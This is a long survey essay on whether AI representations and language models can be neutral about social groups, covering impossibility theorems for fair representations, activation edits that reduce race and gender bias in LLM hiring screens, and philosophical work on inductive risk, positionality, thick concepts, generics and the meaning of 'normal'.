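*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee that every classifier built on it will be fair. Some researchers have hoped for this guarantee, so that they could clean a representation once and then let banks, universities and employers build any classifier on it. The guarantee would have to cover even a classifier that a prejudiced employer designed to be unfair. The paper considers two standards of fairness. Under demographic parity, a classifier accepts the same share of each group. Under equalised odds, its error rate among qualified people is the same in each group, and so is its error rate among unqualified people.

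The first result, from Lechner and colleagues, is that any rule that accepts some people and rejects others violates demographic parity for some population. Suppose a representation keeps only typing speed, and an employer accepts fast typists. If its applicants are all either young people who type fast or old people who type slowly, the employer accepts all the young applicants and none of the old ones. A designer who knows the applicants in advance can avoid this problem, and most earlier successes depended on that knowledge. But applicants differ between branches of the same bank and from one year to the next.

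The second result keeps the population fixed. Suppose an employer wants to choose nurses and accountants from the same applicants, and the share of qualified people differs between two groups for at least one of the jobs. By the theorem, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee equalised odds on both.

The proof applies a classifier built for one job to hiring for another. Perfect accuracy means that someone can build a classifier that picks exactly the qualified accountants. The guarantee covers every classifier, so this one must satisfy equalised odds even when an employer uses it to hire nurses. Likewise, the nursing classifier must satisfy equalised odds when an employer uses it to hire accountants. Each group can then be divided into four categories of people, those qualified for both jobs, nursing only, accounting only, or neither.

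- Using the accounting classifier to hire nurses: the ratio of "both" to "nursing only" must be the same in each group, and so must the ratio of "accounting only" to "neither".
- Using the nursing classifier to hire accountants: the ratio of "both" to "accounting only" must be the same in each group, and so must the ratio of "nursing only" to "neither".

Together, these ratios fix the share of each group in every box. Both groups must then have the same share of qualified nurses and the same share of qualified accountants, which contradicts the starting assumption. (The proof overlooks the case in which one task is the exact opposite of the other, but choosing everyone except the nurses is hardly a new task.)

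Perfect accuracy and protection against every possible misuse are demanding requirements, and weaker guarantees may be possible. *Fair Representation* (2021) derives approximate guarantees for tasks not known in advance, covering seven standards of fairness. These guarantees are exact only in the special case where the standards don't conflict. Lechner's theorems also don't rule out making one known decision fair for one known population.

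### Editing models that screen job applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They asked the models to decide whom to interview and instructed them not to discriminate. The instructions worked in a simple test. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. None of the explanations the models gave for their decisions mentioned race or gender.

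Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal vectors while the models ran. They found directions for race and gender by comparing average vectors for different groups in a separate, artificial dataset. Their edit resembles the one from 2016, with one important change:

v' = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction for race or gender, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, the edit sets every vector's value along u to 2, whereas the older formula would set it to 0. Setting the value to 0 badly damaged some models, perhaps because such vectors had rarely occurred in training. The edit applies to every token in every layer.

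After the edit, interview rates usually differed by less than 1 percentage point and always by less than 2.5. The edit also reduced bias from proxies. When résumés had no informative name but mentioned a college alumni network, the models favoured Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over Georgetown and Emory. The edit largely removed this preference, although its directions came from a dataset without these colleges. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small) and 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B).

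Other internal edits have reduced models' general performance far more. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) reports that using a method called BiasEdit against gender bias cut a small Llama model's score on easy science questions from 68% to 38%. With another method, FairSteer, the score was 69%. The paper promotes a rival technique, so the researchers had some incentive to show these methods performing poorly, but a thirty-point drop is hard to explain that way.

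Setting everyone to a midpoint works whichever group a model favours, which is useful because the favoured group varies between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.6, and one from 2026 showed no detectable gap. Giving Black applicants a fixed bonus would have helped correct the first model's bias but increased the second's.

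However, an edit covers only the categories that someone chose. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that 29 models tended to favour women and Black candidates but penalised disabled candidates. Removing the directions for race and gender does not ensure that a model will treat disabled candidates neutrally. Karvonen and Marks tested only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female).

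Models can also represent groups differently even when interview rates are equal. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used a similar set of résumés and found a direction inside models that tracks expertise. Pushing the models' vectors along this direction changed the models' hiring decisions. The study concludes that measuring only behaviour often understates the distinctions a model encodes, so two candidates can get the same answer even when the model represents one as more competent.

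Karvonen and Marks say they aimed to stop race and gender from affecting particular decisions, and that an edited model may still link "nurse" with caregiving. They don't claim to have made their models neutral in general. Their standard is that the same résumé should get the same answer whatever the name on it. This is a sensible kind of equality for interviews, but it takes the résumé as given, so it doesn't help someone whose résumé is thinner because earlier employers turned her away.

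Removing group information may well be enough for a company that uses a model only to screen applicants, since the company can check interview rates for its own applicants and adjust the edit. The developer of a general chatbot has no single decision to check. The chatbot has to use gender to work out which of two people "she" refers to, and a doctor may need it to take a patient's sex into account. Removing gender information everywhere might help in hiring, but it could make the same model worse at interpreting a sentence or a medical history.

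## Whether social categories can be described from no standpoint

An engineer who makes a hiring model treat men and women alike has still chosen which groups to compare and which decision to equalise. Another engineer might have chosen age or disability. A representation with no standpoint, the fifth sense of "neutral", wouldn't depend on such choices. Several philosophers have argued that even perfect data couldn't provide one. One of the oldest arguments is about the consequences of mistakes and doesn't involve prejudice.

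### How sure is sure enough?

Most people accept that values influence which problems scientists study. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists also make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where induction means drawing conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

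The same reasoning applies to a program that has to choose a pronoun for a nurse. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.87 to the nurse being a woman. The expected harm of a pronoun is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by how bad the mistake would be.

- If both mistakes cost 1, "she" has an expected cost of 0.13 and "he" has 0.87, so the program should write "she".
- If calling a man "she" costs 10 and calling a woman "he" costs 1, "she" has an expected cost of 1.3 and "he" still has 0.87, so it should write "he".
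- If both mistakes cost 1 and "they" always costs 0.1 because it is slightly less clear, it should write "they".

The evidence is the same in each case, and only the consequences of a mistake differ. Data could show how much people mind each mistake, but not how much weight their feelings should get.

Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* extends Rudner's argument to machine learning. A program that recognises human shapes 70% of the time could be good enough to switch on office lights, but a self-driving car needs one that is close to perfect.

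Johnson's main example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US judges. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 cases and found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't indicate the same risk in both groups and also produce equal rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders across them. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and Johnson argues that this requires weighing the harm each mistake does.

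Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require values, but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor wants the vaccine for children, and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for monkeys but not for children, so a scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would fail either the doctor or the vet. Jeffrey's solution was to give both the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

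This seems to suit language models, since they output probabilities. The model would supply the 0.87, and whoever used it would supply the values.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 0.87 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.87, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Still, he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view, and he admitted that his view didn't look much like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability. Steele later conceded, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but defended his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

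Rudner's answer is weak when applied to the calculation inside a language model. The model multiplies and adds numbers to produce a probability, and none of these steps amounts to accepting that the probability is correct. Johnson leaves open whether a machine's probabilities could escape the argument in this way, but she replies that most programs also classify people and make decisions. Chatbots do this when a user asks for a story about a nurse. The chatbot writes "she" or "he" without showing the user the probability of either word.

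Values also affect how developers train a model. Training usually minimises the average penalty over all the text, which gives a rarely mentioned group very little influence on the total. Suppose that 99% of the passages about nurses concern locally trained nurses and 1% concern nurses who trained abroad, and that a developer can build either of two models (the figures are invented):

| Model | Penalty for local nurses | Penalty for nurses trained abroad | Average over passages | Average if each group counts equally |
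|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.515 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.521 | 0.56 |

Ordinary training would slightly favour A, even though A is far worse at predicting text about nurses from abroad. A developer who thought both groups should count equally would choose B. This conflict would disappear if a single model could do best on both groups, as a large enough model with perfect data might. Inductive risk is therefore a good reason to think that real systems depend on somebody's values, but a weaker reason to think that a probability learned from perfect data does.

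Johnson also argues, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, that even aims that look purely scientific, such as simplicity, can bring in social values. US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes, because the trials had ignored average differences in metabolism. Treating all patients alike made for the simplest theory, but in practice it meant treating men as the typical patient. Research twenty years later found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have, which left many of them unfit to drive the next morning.

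A defender of value-free science could reply that the Ambien dose was simply wrong and that better data exposed the mistake. That seems right in this case, but the researchers could find the mistake only by comparing women with men, so somebody first had to decide that sex was worth recording.

### What would be left of the category?

Recording sex or gender also requires some idea of what it is. The philosopher Sally Haslanger has proposed that being a woman is partly a matter of being socially subordinated because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. On this account, a society that ended this subordination would still have female people but no women, in her sense of the word.

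*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies a similar idea to how researchers look for discrimination. In a standard example, Berkeley's graduate programs in the 1970s accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

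Researchers often diagram how sex affects admission, with one arrow directly from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. The direct arrow stands for discrimination. To measure it, they imagine changing an applicant's sex while keeping the choice of department fixed.

That step assumes that sex is a trait separate from the things it causes, such as an application to study history. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption, arguing that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. For example, the expectation that women will study some subjects rather than others may be part of that status, not merely a result of it. If so, "the same applicant with a different sex" isn't a well-defined person. They think the usual interpretation of experiments that change only the name on a résumé makes the same mistake.

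To represent women and men completely equally, an engineer would have to even out how strongly a model associates each with nursing, childcare, pay, clothing and everything else. If a social category consists of such relations, nothing social would then remain in the representation. Similarly, a model could lose the association between landlords and greed and still represent landlords, but not if it also lost their association with owning property and collecting rent.

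However, the argument shows only that an engineer can't remove every association, not that any particular one has to stay. The association between women and nursing seems more like the one between landlords and greed than the one between landlords and rent. If half of all nurses were men, there would still be women on almost any account, including Haslanger's as long as women remained subordinated in other ways.

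A defender of neutral description could add that describing a category doesn't mean endorsing it. Census takers can record how many women live in a town without approving of how the town treats them. This is true even of categories that obviously consist of unjust relations. A historian can't explain what a slave was without mentioning ownership and force, but can record that a household held four slaves without approving of slavery. A representation could therefore include the social relations that make up a category and still be *non-evaluative*.

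A census probably can't describe people from no standpoint, because somebody has to choose its categories. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) argues that racial classification is embedded in state institutions and isn't just an abstract label. The 1930 US census, for instance, listed "Mexican" as a race, while the 1940 census counted most of the same people as white. Both censuses could be accurate by their own rules, but counting people could not show whether either set of rules was free of a standpoint.

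*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the social nature of gender. It argues that people settle what someone's gender is through language rather than appearance, and that guessing from appearance is the root of misgendering. If that is right, a system that learns from text has an advantage over one that learns from photographs. The argument is most plausible for what people say about themselves. But training text mixes self-descriptions with what other people say about them, and there is no general reason why a model that learns only to predict the next word would give the self-descriptions more weight.

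### People who respond to their descriptions

A correct description of a group may not stay correct, because people can react to it. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. When experts classify people, the classification changes how those people behave and understand themselves, and the experts then have to revise it. One of his examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis became better known, more patients fitted it and described more personalities, which changed what doctors expected from later patients.

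Language models could take part in such a loop. If a careers chatbot always wrote about nurses as women, some boys might lose interest in nursing. Even fewer male nurses would then appear in later text, and the next model trained on that text would associate nursing with women more strongly.

The evidence for the early stages is fairly good. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects estimates that people used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and for about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases by late that year. It also cites a study that found words typical of language models had become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. In experiments, writing with a model that favoured one side of a debate changed the opinions people reported afterwards, and AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more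 Western in style.

These studies measured wording, style and opinions. They didn't follow members of a social group to see whether a model's descriptions changed how they lived or saw themselves, which a full loop would require. The experiment with Indian writers comes closest, but writing in a more Western style for one task is a much smaller change than becoming a different kind of person. It is plausible that model-written text changes the groups it describes, but these results don't establish it.

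Even if such loops occur, some descriptions can still be accurate. An opinion poll may influence an election and still correctly report opinion on the day of the interviews. The problem is worse for general claims about what nurses are like, or forecasts of who will become one. Publishing those claims can help make them true or false, so a developer whose model repeats them to millions of people has some influence over the facts the model is supposed to match.

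### Nowhere, everywhere or somewhere

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, object to the word "bias" because it implies a standard to judge against. A law or a benchmark can supply that standard when a program makes decisions, but they argue that nothing does for general conversation and writing. Calling a chatbot biased suggests that it could have an unbiased position, and they deny that one exists. One of their examples is a website that requires people to use their real names. Asking whether this rule is biased leaves out the question of who decides what a real name is.

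Murray-Rust and colleagues suggest talking about a model's "positionality", a term from feminist philosophy for the social position from which someone knows and speaks. Some researchers already publish statements about their own positionality. Murray-Rust and colleagues think that a model's position builds up in layers, from the training text through post-training and the company's instructions to the conversation itself. Developers don't always get the position they intended. For example, filters meant to remove harmful material from C4, a large collection of web text, also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

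One objection is that a model can't have a position in the way a person does, because it has no life story and can't take responsibility for what it says. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that people treat models as speakers anyway, and often believe them more than they should. Asking where a model's words come from is therefore useful even if the model isn't really a speaker.

Asking what position a model describes people from is useful, but it doesn't replace asking about bias. Knowing who built a model, and from which text, doesn't settle whether it treats anybody badly. People can also choose a standard for open-ended writing. A publisher could require stories about immigrant and local nurses to give both groups the same range of personalities, and then check whether they do. This check doesn't require an unbiased position because it compares the two groups with each other.

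Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models might go beyond any single standpoint. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Critics doubted that people could set so much of themselves aside. Neuman points out that a language model has no class or childhood to set aside, although it has learned from the writing of many kinds of people. It might therefore become impartial by combining points of view instead of removing them. He calls this a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere".

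Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and raises many of the objections himself. Richer and more educated people produce more of the training text, and outsiders may write much of the text about marginalised groups. An answer that looks impartial might be an average of the training text, the outlook of educated professionals, or a habit from post-training. Developers could give some groups' writing more weight, but they would have to choose whether to weight by population, vulnerability, past exclusion or something else, and Neuman accepts that "There is no neutral answer". Murray-Rust and colleagues call the supposed everywhere "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address", making the same point against him.

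Better data wouldn't remove this difficulty. Neuman notes that the economist John Harsanyi, like Rawls, imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but Harsanyi concluded that they should maximise expected welfare, while Rawls gave priority to the worst off. Suppose that policy A gives nine people 10 units of welfare and one person 1 unit, while policy B gives all ten people 8 units. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten can expect 9.1 units from A and 8 from B, so A is better by Harsanyi's rule. B is better by Rawls's, because its worst-off person has 8 units instead of 1. Both rules take everyone into account and ignore who they are, yet they rank the policies differently.

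Neuman proposes some useful tests. In one, researchers would describe invented groups called the Orins, Belans and Taves, with set incomes, health and opportunities, and ask a model to choose a policy for them. If its choice changed when the groups were given familiar names, such as "Black" and "white", the model would be responding to the labels and not just to the circumstances. In his abstract, Neuman promises data on how people and models judge moral dilemmas, but the paper describes the tests without reporting results.

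*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) put questions about worldviews to eight models ten times each, without giving them an identity, and on some topics all eight gave the same answer. Calling the model a philosopher moved its answers towards a spiritualist view of reality, while calling it a tax accountant moved them towards a belief in hierarchical authority. The models can therefore take up many points of view, as Neuman supposes, but their shared answers suggest a fairly specific default, as Murray-Rust and colleagues would expect. The agreement isn't decisive, though, since the models may have agreed on topics where most people do too.

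### Fairer without being free of values

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model can't be completely neutral about politics. A moderate view between left and right is still a political view, and taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality reflects values such as tolerance. But they agree with the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies them to the question "Should hospitals recruit more men as nurses?"

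| Approach | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | It gives the share of nurses who are men but no recommendation | Readers may think it endorses that share |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all the reasonable views | Somebody decides which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as one-sided | The answer may still sway the reader |
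| Uniform neutrality | It gives every user the same answer | It ignores what a particular user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches the user's own leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's overall leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse them |

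Some of these approaches conflict. A uniformly neutral model would give a feminist and a traditionalist the same answer about nurses, while a reflectively neutral model would give each an answer closer to their own view. No single scale can therefore measure progress toward both kinds of neutrality.

Fisher and colleagues also had to make political judgements to test models. They decided that models should answer questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights directly, but give a range of views on most other political opinions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave a range of views on 69% of the rights questions, which wasn't the response they wanted, though a government that disputes some of those rights might have preferred it.

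Inductive risk, the social nature of categories and positionality all give some support to the claim that no description is free of all values, but they don't show that no description is fairer between given parties than another.

Suppose one newspaper mentions a burglar's nationality only when the burglar is foreign, and another never mentions it. Both have decided that burglary is worth reporting, so neither is free of values. But the second treats foreign and local residents more fairly, because it follows the same rule for both. A language model that learned from the first newspaper would probably associate foreigners with burglary even if they committed no more of it than anyone else.

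The White House budget office suggested testing for political bias with paired prompts, which rely on the same kind of comparison. They can show that a model treats one side worse than the other without anyone defining a perfectly neutral answer.

Such a comparison applies only to particular groups and a particular kind of treatment. The second newspaper might still be unfair to poor people if it reports every burglary and ignores tax fraud. Comparisons also become harder when people disagree about who belongs to each group. Anyone testing whether a model treats immigrants and locals alike must first decide who still counts as an immigrant.

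## Describing and prescribing in ordinary language

A *non-evaluative* representation would have to separate the fact that most nurses are women from the opinion that nurses should be women. Comparing how a model treats two groups can reveal unfairness, but it can't show whether the model has separated the two. A model that learns only from text depends on writers to mark the difference, which they often don't do.

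### No "ought" from "is" alone

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Philosophers now use the name Hume's Law for the principle that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, this means that, except in trivial cases, a valid argument for an evaluative conclusion must have at least one evaluative premise.

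"Most nurses are women, so nurses should be women" breaks this rule. The argument would be valid with an extra premise, such as "the people who mostly do a job should be the ones who do it". That premise can go unstated in conversation, though few people would accept it if they saw it written down.

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the shopping list includes butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by crossing out "butter". If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should cross the word out. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a description is supposed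 to match the world, while an instruction is supposed to get the world to match it.

Children can use the distinction long before they can define it. In *Young Children Understand the Normative Implications of Future-Directed Speech Acts*, Lohse, Gräfenhain and colleagues (2014) had children watch a speaker either tell someone to do something or predict that the person would do it. The person then did something else. From the age of four, children blamed the speaker if the statement was a prediction and the other person if it was an instruction.

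Grammar helped these children because orders and predictions usually have different forms. But "You will wear blue" can be either, and the words on Anscombe's two sheets of paper may not show which one is the shopping list.

### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists make a similar distinction for groups. A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. The two can differ. Many drivers exceed the speed limit without thinking they should, and many people approve of giving blood but never do it.

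Even behaviour that everyone shares may involve no approval. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, repeat an example about animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source. They do so because of the landscape, and no animal needs to punish another for drinking elsewhere. Anagnou and Salge count a shared pattern as a norm only if group members sustain it by how they react to one another. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, similarly require a norm to have a widespread pattern of approval or disapproval behind it. They call a behaviour a convention if people merely copy what others did before.

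By this standard, the share of women among nurses is not an injunctive norm. Evidence of one would be how people react when a man becomes a nurse, such as his friends' jokes or his father's disappointment. Some of those reactions end up in text, but others are harder to find there because people follow norms they can't put into words. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. A reader could learn that norm only indirectly, perhaps from stories about people who stood too close.

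Stereotypes often combine descriptive and prescriptive norms. Bosson and colleagues (2022) distinguish the qualities people associate with women and men from "gender rules" about which qualities women and men should and shouldn't show. According to the theory they discuss, these rules are stricter for boys and men. If so, a man who becomes a nurse may face more disapproval than a woman who becomes an engineer, even if both are equally rare.

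The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Erica Carranza divided such rules into four kinds in *What women and men should be, shouldn't be, are allowed to be* (2002). For example, a society might demand more warmth from women than from people in general, forbid weakness more strictly in men, let women be shy, and excuse men from being tidy. An association between words doesn't show which kind of rule, if any, lies behind it. "Woman" might lie close to "shy" because women are shy, because people think they are, or because people mind shyness less in women. Prentice and Carranza also found that people saw women more positively than men relative to society's standards. That comparison only makes sense if people's picture of a group is separate from their standards for it.

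The rules for how men and women should behave also vary within each gender. Hudson and Ghani (2024), in *Sexual Orientation and Race Intersectionally Reduce the Perceived Gendered Nature*, asked 928 people in the United States how desirable 70 traits were in men and women of different races and sexual orientations. How much the rules for men and women differed depended on the race and sexual orientation of the men and women being rated. A writer who says how "women" should behave may therefore apply that rule mainly to some women.

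### "Bossy", "rude" and "lewd"

Some words describe and evaluate at the same time. Someone who calls a colleague bossy reports that she gives a lot of orders and also criticises her for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick", and they include "chaste", "selfish" and "brave". Whether they apply depends on how the world is, but they also tend to give people reasons to act. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate with hardly any description.

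Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that thick words bridge Hume's gap. She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. Since calling the remark rude condemns it, a condemnation seems to follow from a plain fact.

One reply applies the same steps to the word "lewd". They would lead from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd", and from there to "this is bad in a way". Yet many people accept the first claim and reject the last without contradicting themselves. Foot could answer that a word still applies when someone refuses to use it, just as a dried plum is still a prune if someone won't call it one. That may show that the display is lewd, but it doesn't show that the display is bad.

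The reply works best if the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. R. M. Hare and others have held that they can, at least in principle. "Lewd" would then combine a description, roughly "overtly sexual", with disapproval that a speaker could withhold. John McDowell raised a difficulty for this view. He thought that an outsider who can't share, even in imagination, the sexual morality behind the word couldn't predict which new cases the community would call lewd, because the cases have nothing in common except the community's attitude to them.

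If McDowell is right, a learner must know something about people's values to use thick words correctly, but it needn't share them. So a representation of these words can be non-evaluative, provided that it attributes the disapproval to those people.

Pekka Väyrynen argues in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that evaluation isn't part of what thick words mean. In his view, hearers infer it from general norms of conversation, much as a guest may take "There is the door" as a request to leave. *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* defends the opposite view that many, if not all, thick concepts entail an evaluation.

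The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* describes a common test of such claims, which is to add words that cancel the suspected extra message and check whether the result sounds contradictory. "There is the door, but I'm not asking you to leave" sounds fine, while "It was murder, but there was nothing wrong with it" sounds contradictory. "She's bossy, and I mean that as a compliment" is odd but understandable, so the right account may differ from word to word.

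Two features of thick words affect the text a model learns from, whichever account is right. First, people who reject the values behind a word tend to avoid using it. Oscar Wilde was willing to call one story "disgusting" and "horrible", but said "blasphemous" was "not a word of mine". Text that contains "chaste" or "blasphemous" therefore comes disproportionately from people who accept the morality behind those words. Second, writers can apply a thick word unevenly. If they call a woman bossy for giving as many orders as they would expect from a man, the word's frequency reflects their views on who may give orders as well as who gives them.

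### "Boys don't cry"

A sentence can be ambiguous between describing and prescribing even when every word is plain. A "generic" is linguists' term for a general statement about a kind that doesn't specify how many members it covers, such as "tigers have stripes".

Generics are a poor guide to frequency even when they only describe. Haslanger (2014), in *The Normal, the Natural and the Good*, quotes a puzzle from the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, but reject "books are paperbacks", though more than 80% of books are. Leslie's explanation is that people readily generalise striking or dangerous properties. This is a problem for the *accurate* sense of "neutral", because a learner can't tell from a generic about a group whether it applies to most members or hardly any.

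Other generics prescribe behavior instead of describing it. In *Hillary Clinton Is the Only Man in the Obama Administration* (2015), Leslie points out that someone can say "boys don't cry" while knowing that boys do cry. "Friends don't let friends drive drunk" became a slogan because people were letting their friends drive drunk.

Leslie explains this by arguing that some nouns have two senses. "Boy" can refer to boys in the ordinary sense, or to those who live up to the ideals people associate with being a boy. The remark in her title, which she heard from an acquaintance in 2010, uses "man" in the second sense. The acquaintance knew who was male, and was insulting the men in the administration as weak and Clinton as unwomanly. Leslie thinks that a noun acquires this second sense when people believe that members of the group have a role to play and that certain qualities are important for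 it. "Second cousin" has no such sense, because people don't expect anything in particular of second cousins.

Small changes in wording can settle which reading a sentence has.

| Sentence | How people would normally take it |
|---|---|
| Most boys don't cry | A description, which a survey could refute |
| Boys don't cry | Either a description or a rule |
| A boy doesn't cry | A rule |
| Boys shouldn't cry | A rule |

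Haslanger prefers to explain the prescriptive reading by hearers' assumptions rather than by a second sense of the noun. She thinks people commonly assume that regularities come from the nature of things, and that things should express their natures. A hearer who accepts both assumptions can go from "boys don't cry" to "it is in boys' nature not to cry", and then to "there is something wrong with a boy who cries". The second assumption supplies the evaluative premise that Hume's Law requires, but because it is unstated, nobody has had a chance to object to it.

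On this account, the effect of a generic depends on why someone says it. If a storm has cut off the electricity, someone who says "cars have radios" is just telling the neighbours where they can hear a weather report. No one concludes that a car without a radio is defective. Haslanger suggests that listeners infer something about a group's nature when the speaker uses the generic to explain something.

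She tests the two accounts with the example of a coach who shouts "Boys don't cry" at an injured child. The child's parent answers, "No, boys do cry!" If the coach meant only that ideal boys don't cry, the parent hasn't contradicted him. Haslanger thinks the parent has contradicted him, by denying the regularity that the coach's rule relies on. This is convincing if the coach believes he is reporting a fact about boys. But a coach who answered "Not on my team" would have been stating a rule, and Leslie's account fits him better.

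A generalization such as "women are more submissive than men" can mislead even when figures support it. In *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* (2010), Haslanger denies this claim, although she accepts that the facts may seem to support it, because the sentence ordinarily lets hearers infer that something about women makes them submissive, when the cause may be how people treat them. But it would be risky to deny every true statistic that somebody might misread. "Women in this survey deferred to men more often" reports a finding while inviting that inference less strongly, and readers can still ask why it happened.

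### A normal amount of television

The word "normal" can mean "usual", as in a normal temperature for June, or "as it should be", as in a normal heartbeat. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), found that everyday use often falls between the two. They divided 92 people into three groups and asked about 20 quantities. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal, and the third gave a normal amount. For hours of television a day, the mean answers were:

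- Average: 4.00
- Ideal: 2.34
- Normal: 3.03

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, whereas Bear and Knobe would have expected about a third by chance. In one exception, people thought that doctors ran 17.8 minutes late on average and that the ideal delay was 4 minutes, but put a normal delay at 18.5. Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the result doesn't show how often this matters in ordinary speech.

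The group could have had a mean of 3.03 even if nobody in it had a blended idea of normality. The mean would have been about the same if 58% had taken "normal" to mean "ideal" and answered 2.34, and the rest had taken it to mean "average" and answered 4.

In another experiment, which deals with this better, Bear and Knobe showed 302 people pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it worked. They varied which lengths were common and which got the best grades. People then adjusted a picture to show either a normal stagnar or an average one. The "normal" lengths moved towards both the common lengths and the best ones. The "average" lengths followed the common ones and moved slightly away from the best, so people hadn't simply misjudged the average. Each person gave one answer, and 47% of the "normal" answers fell between the average and the ideal,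 again compared with a third expected by chance. Usefulness for hunting is still a standard for judging stagnars, though not a moral one.

Someone who reads that three hours of television is normal therefore can't tell that people think others watch four hours, or that they would recommend a little over two. Whether a language model learns the same blend is a separate question. "Normal" causes more trouble when writers apply it to families or bodies, because a reader may take "unusual" to mean "wrong".

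### From common to right

People also draw prescriptive conclusions when nobody has used an ambiguous word. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told children about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who did harmless things differently. The children then met a Hibble who, for example, played with the toys that Glerks typically played with. The University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* reports that children aged 4 to 13 thought it was bad for individuals to differ from their group. The tendency declined with age, and adults didn't make the same judgements. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, when the difference was in musical taste, children explained their disapproval with phrases like "that's not allowed". *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* also found the tendency in mainland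 China, with some variation.

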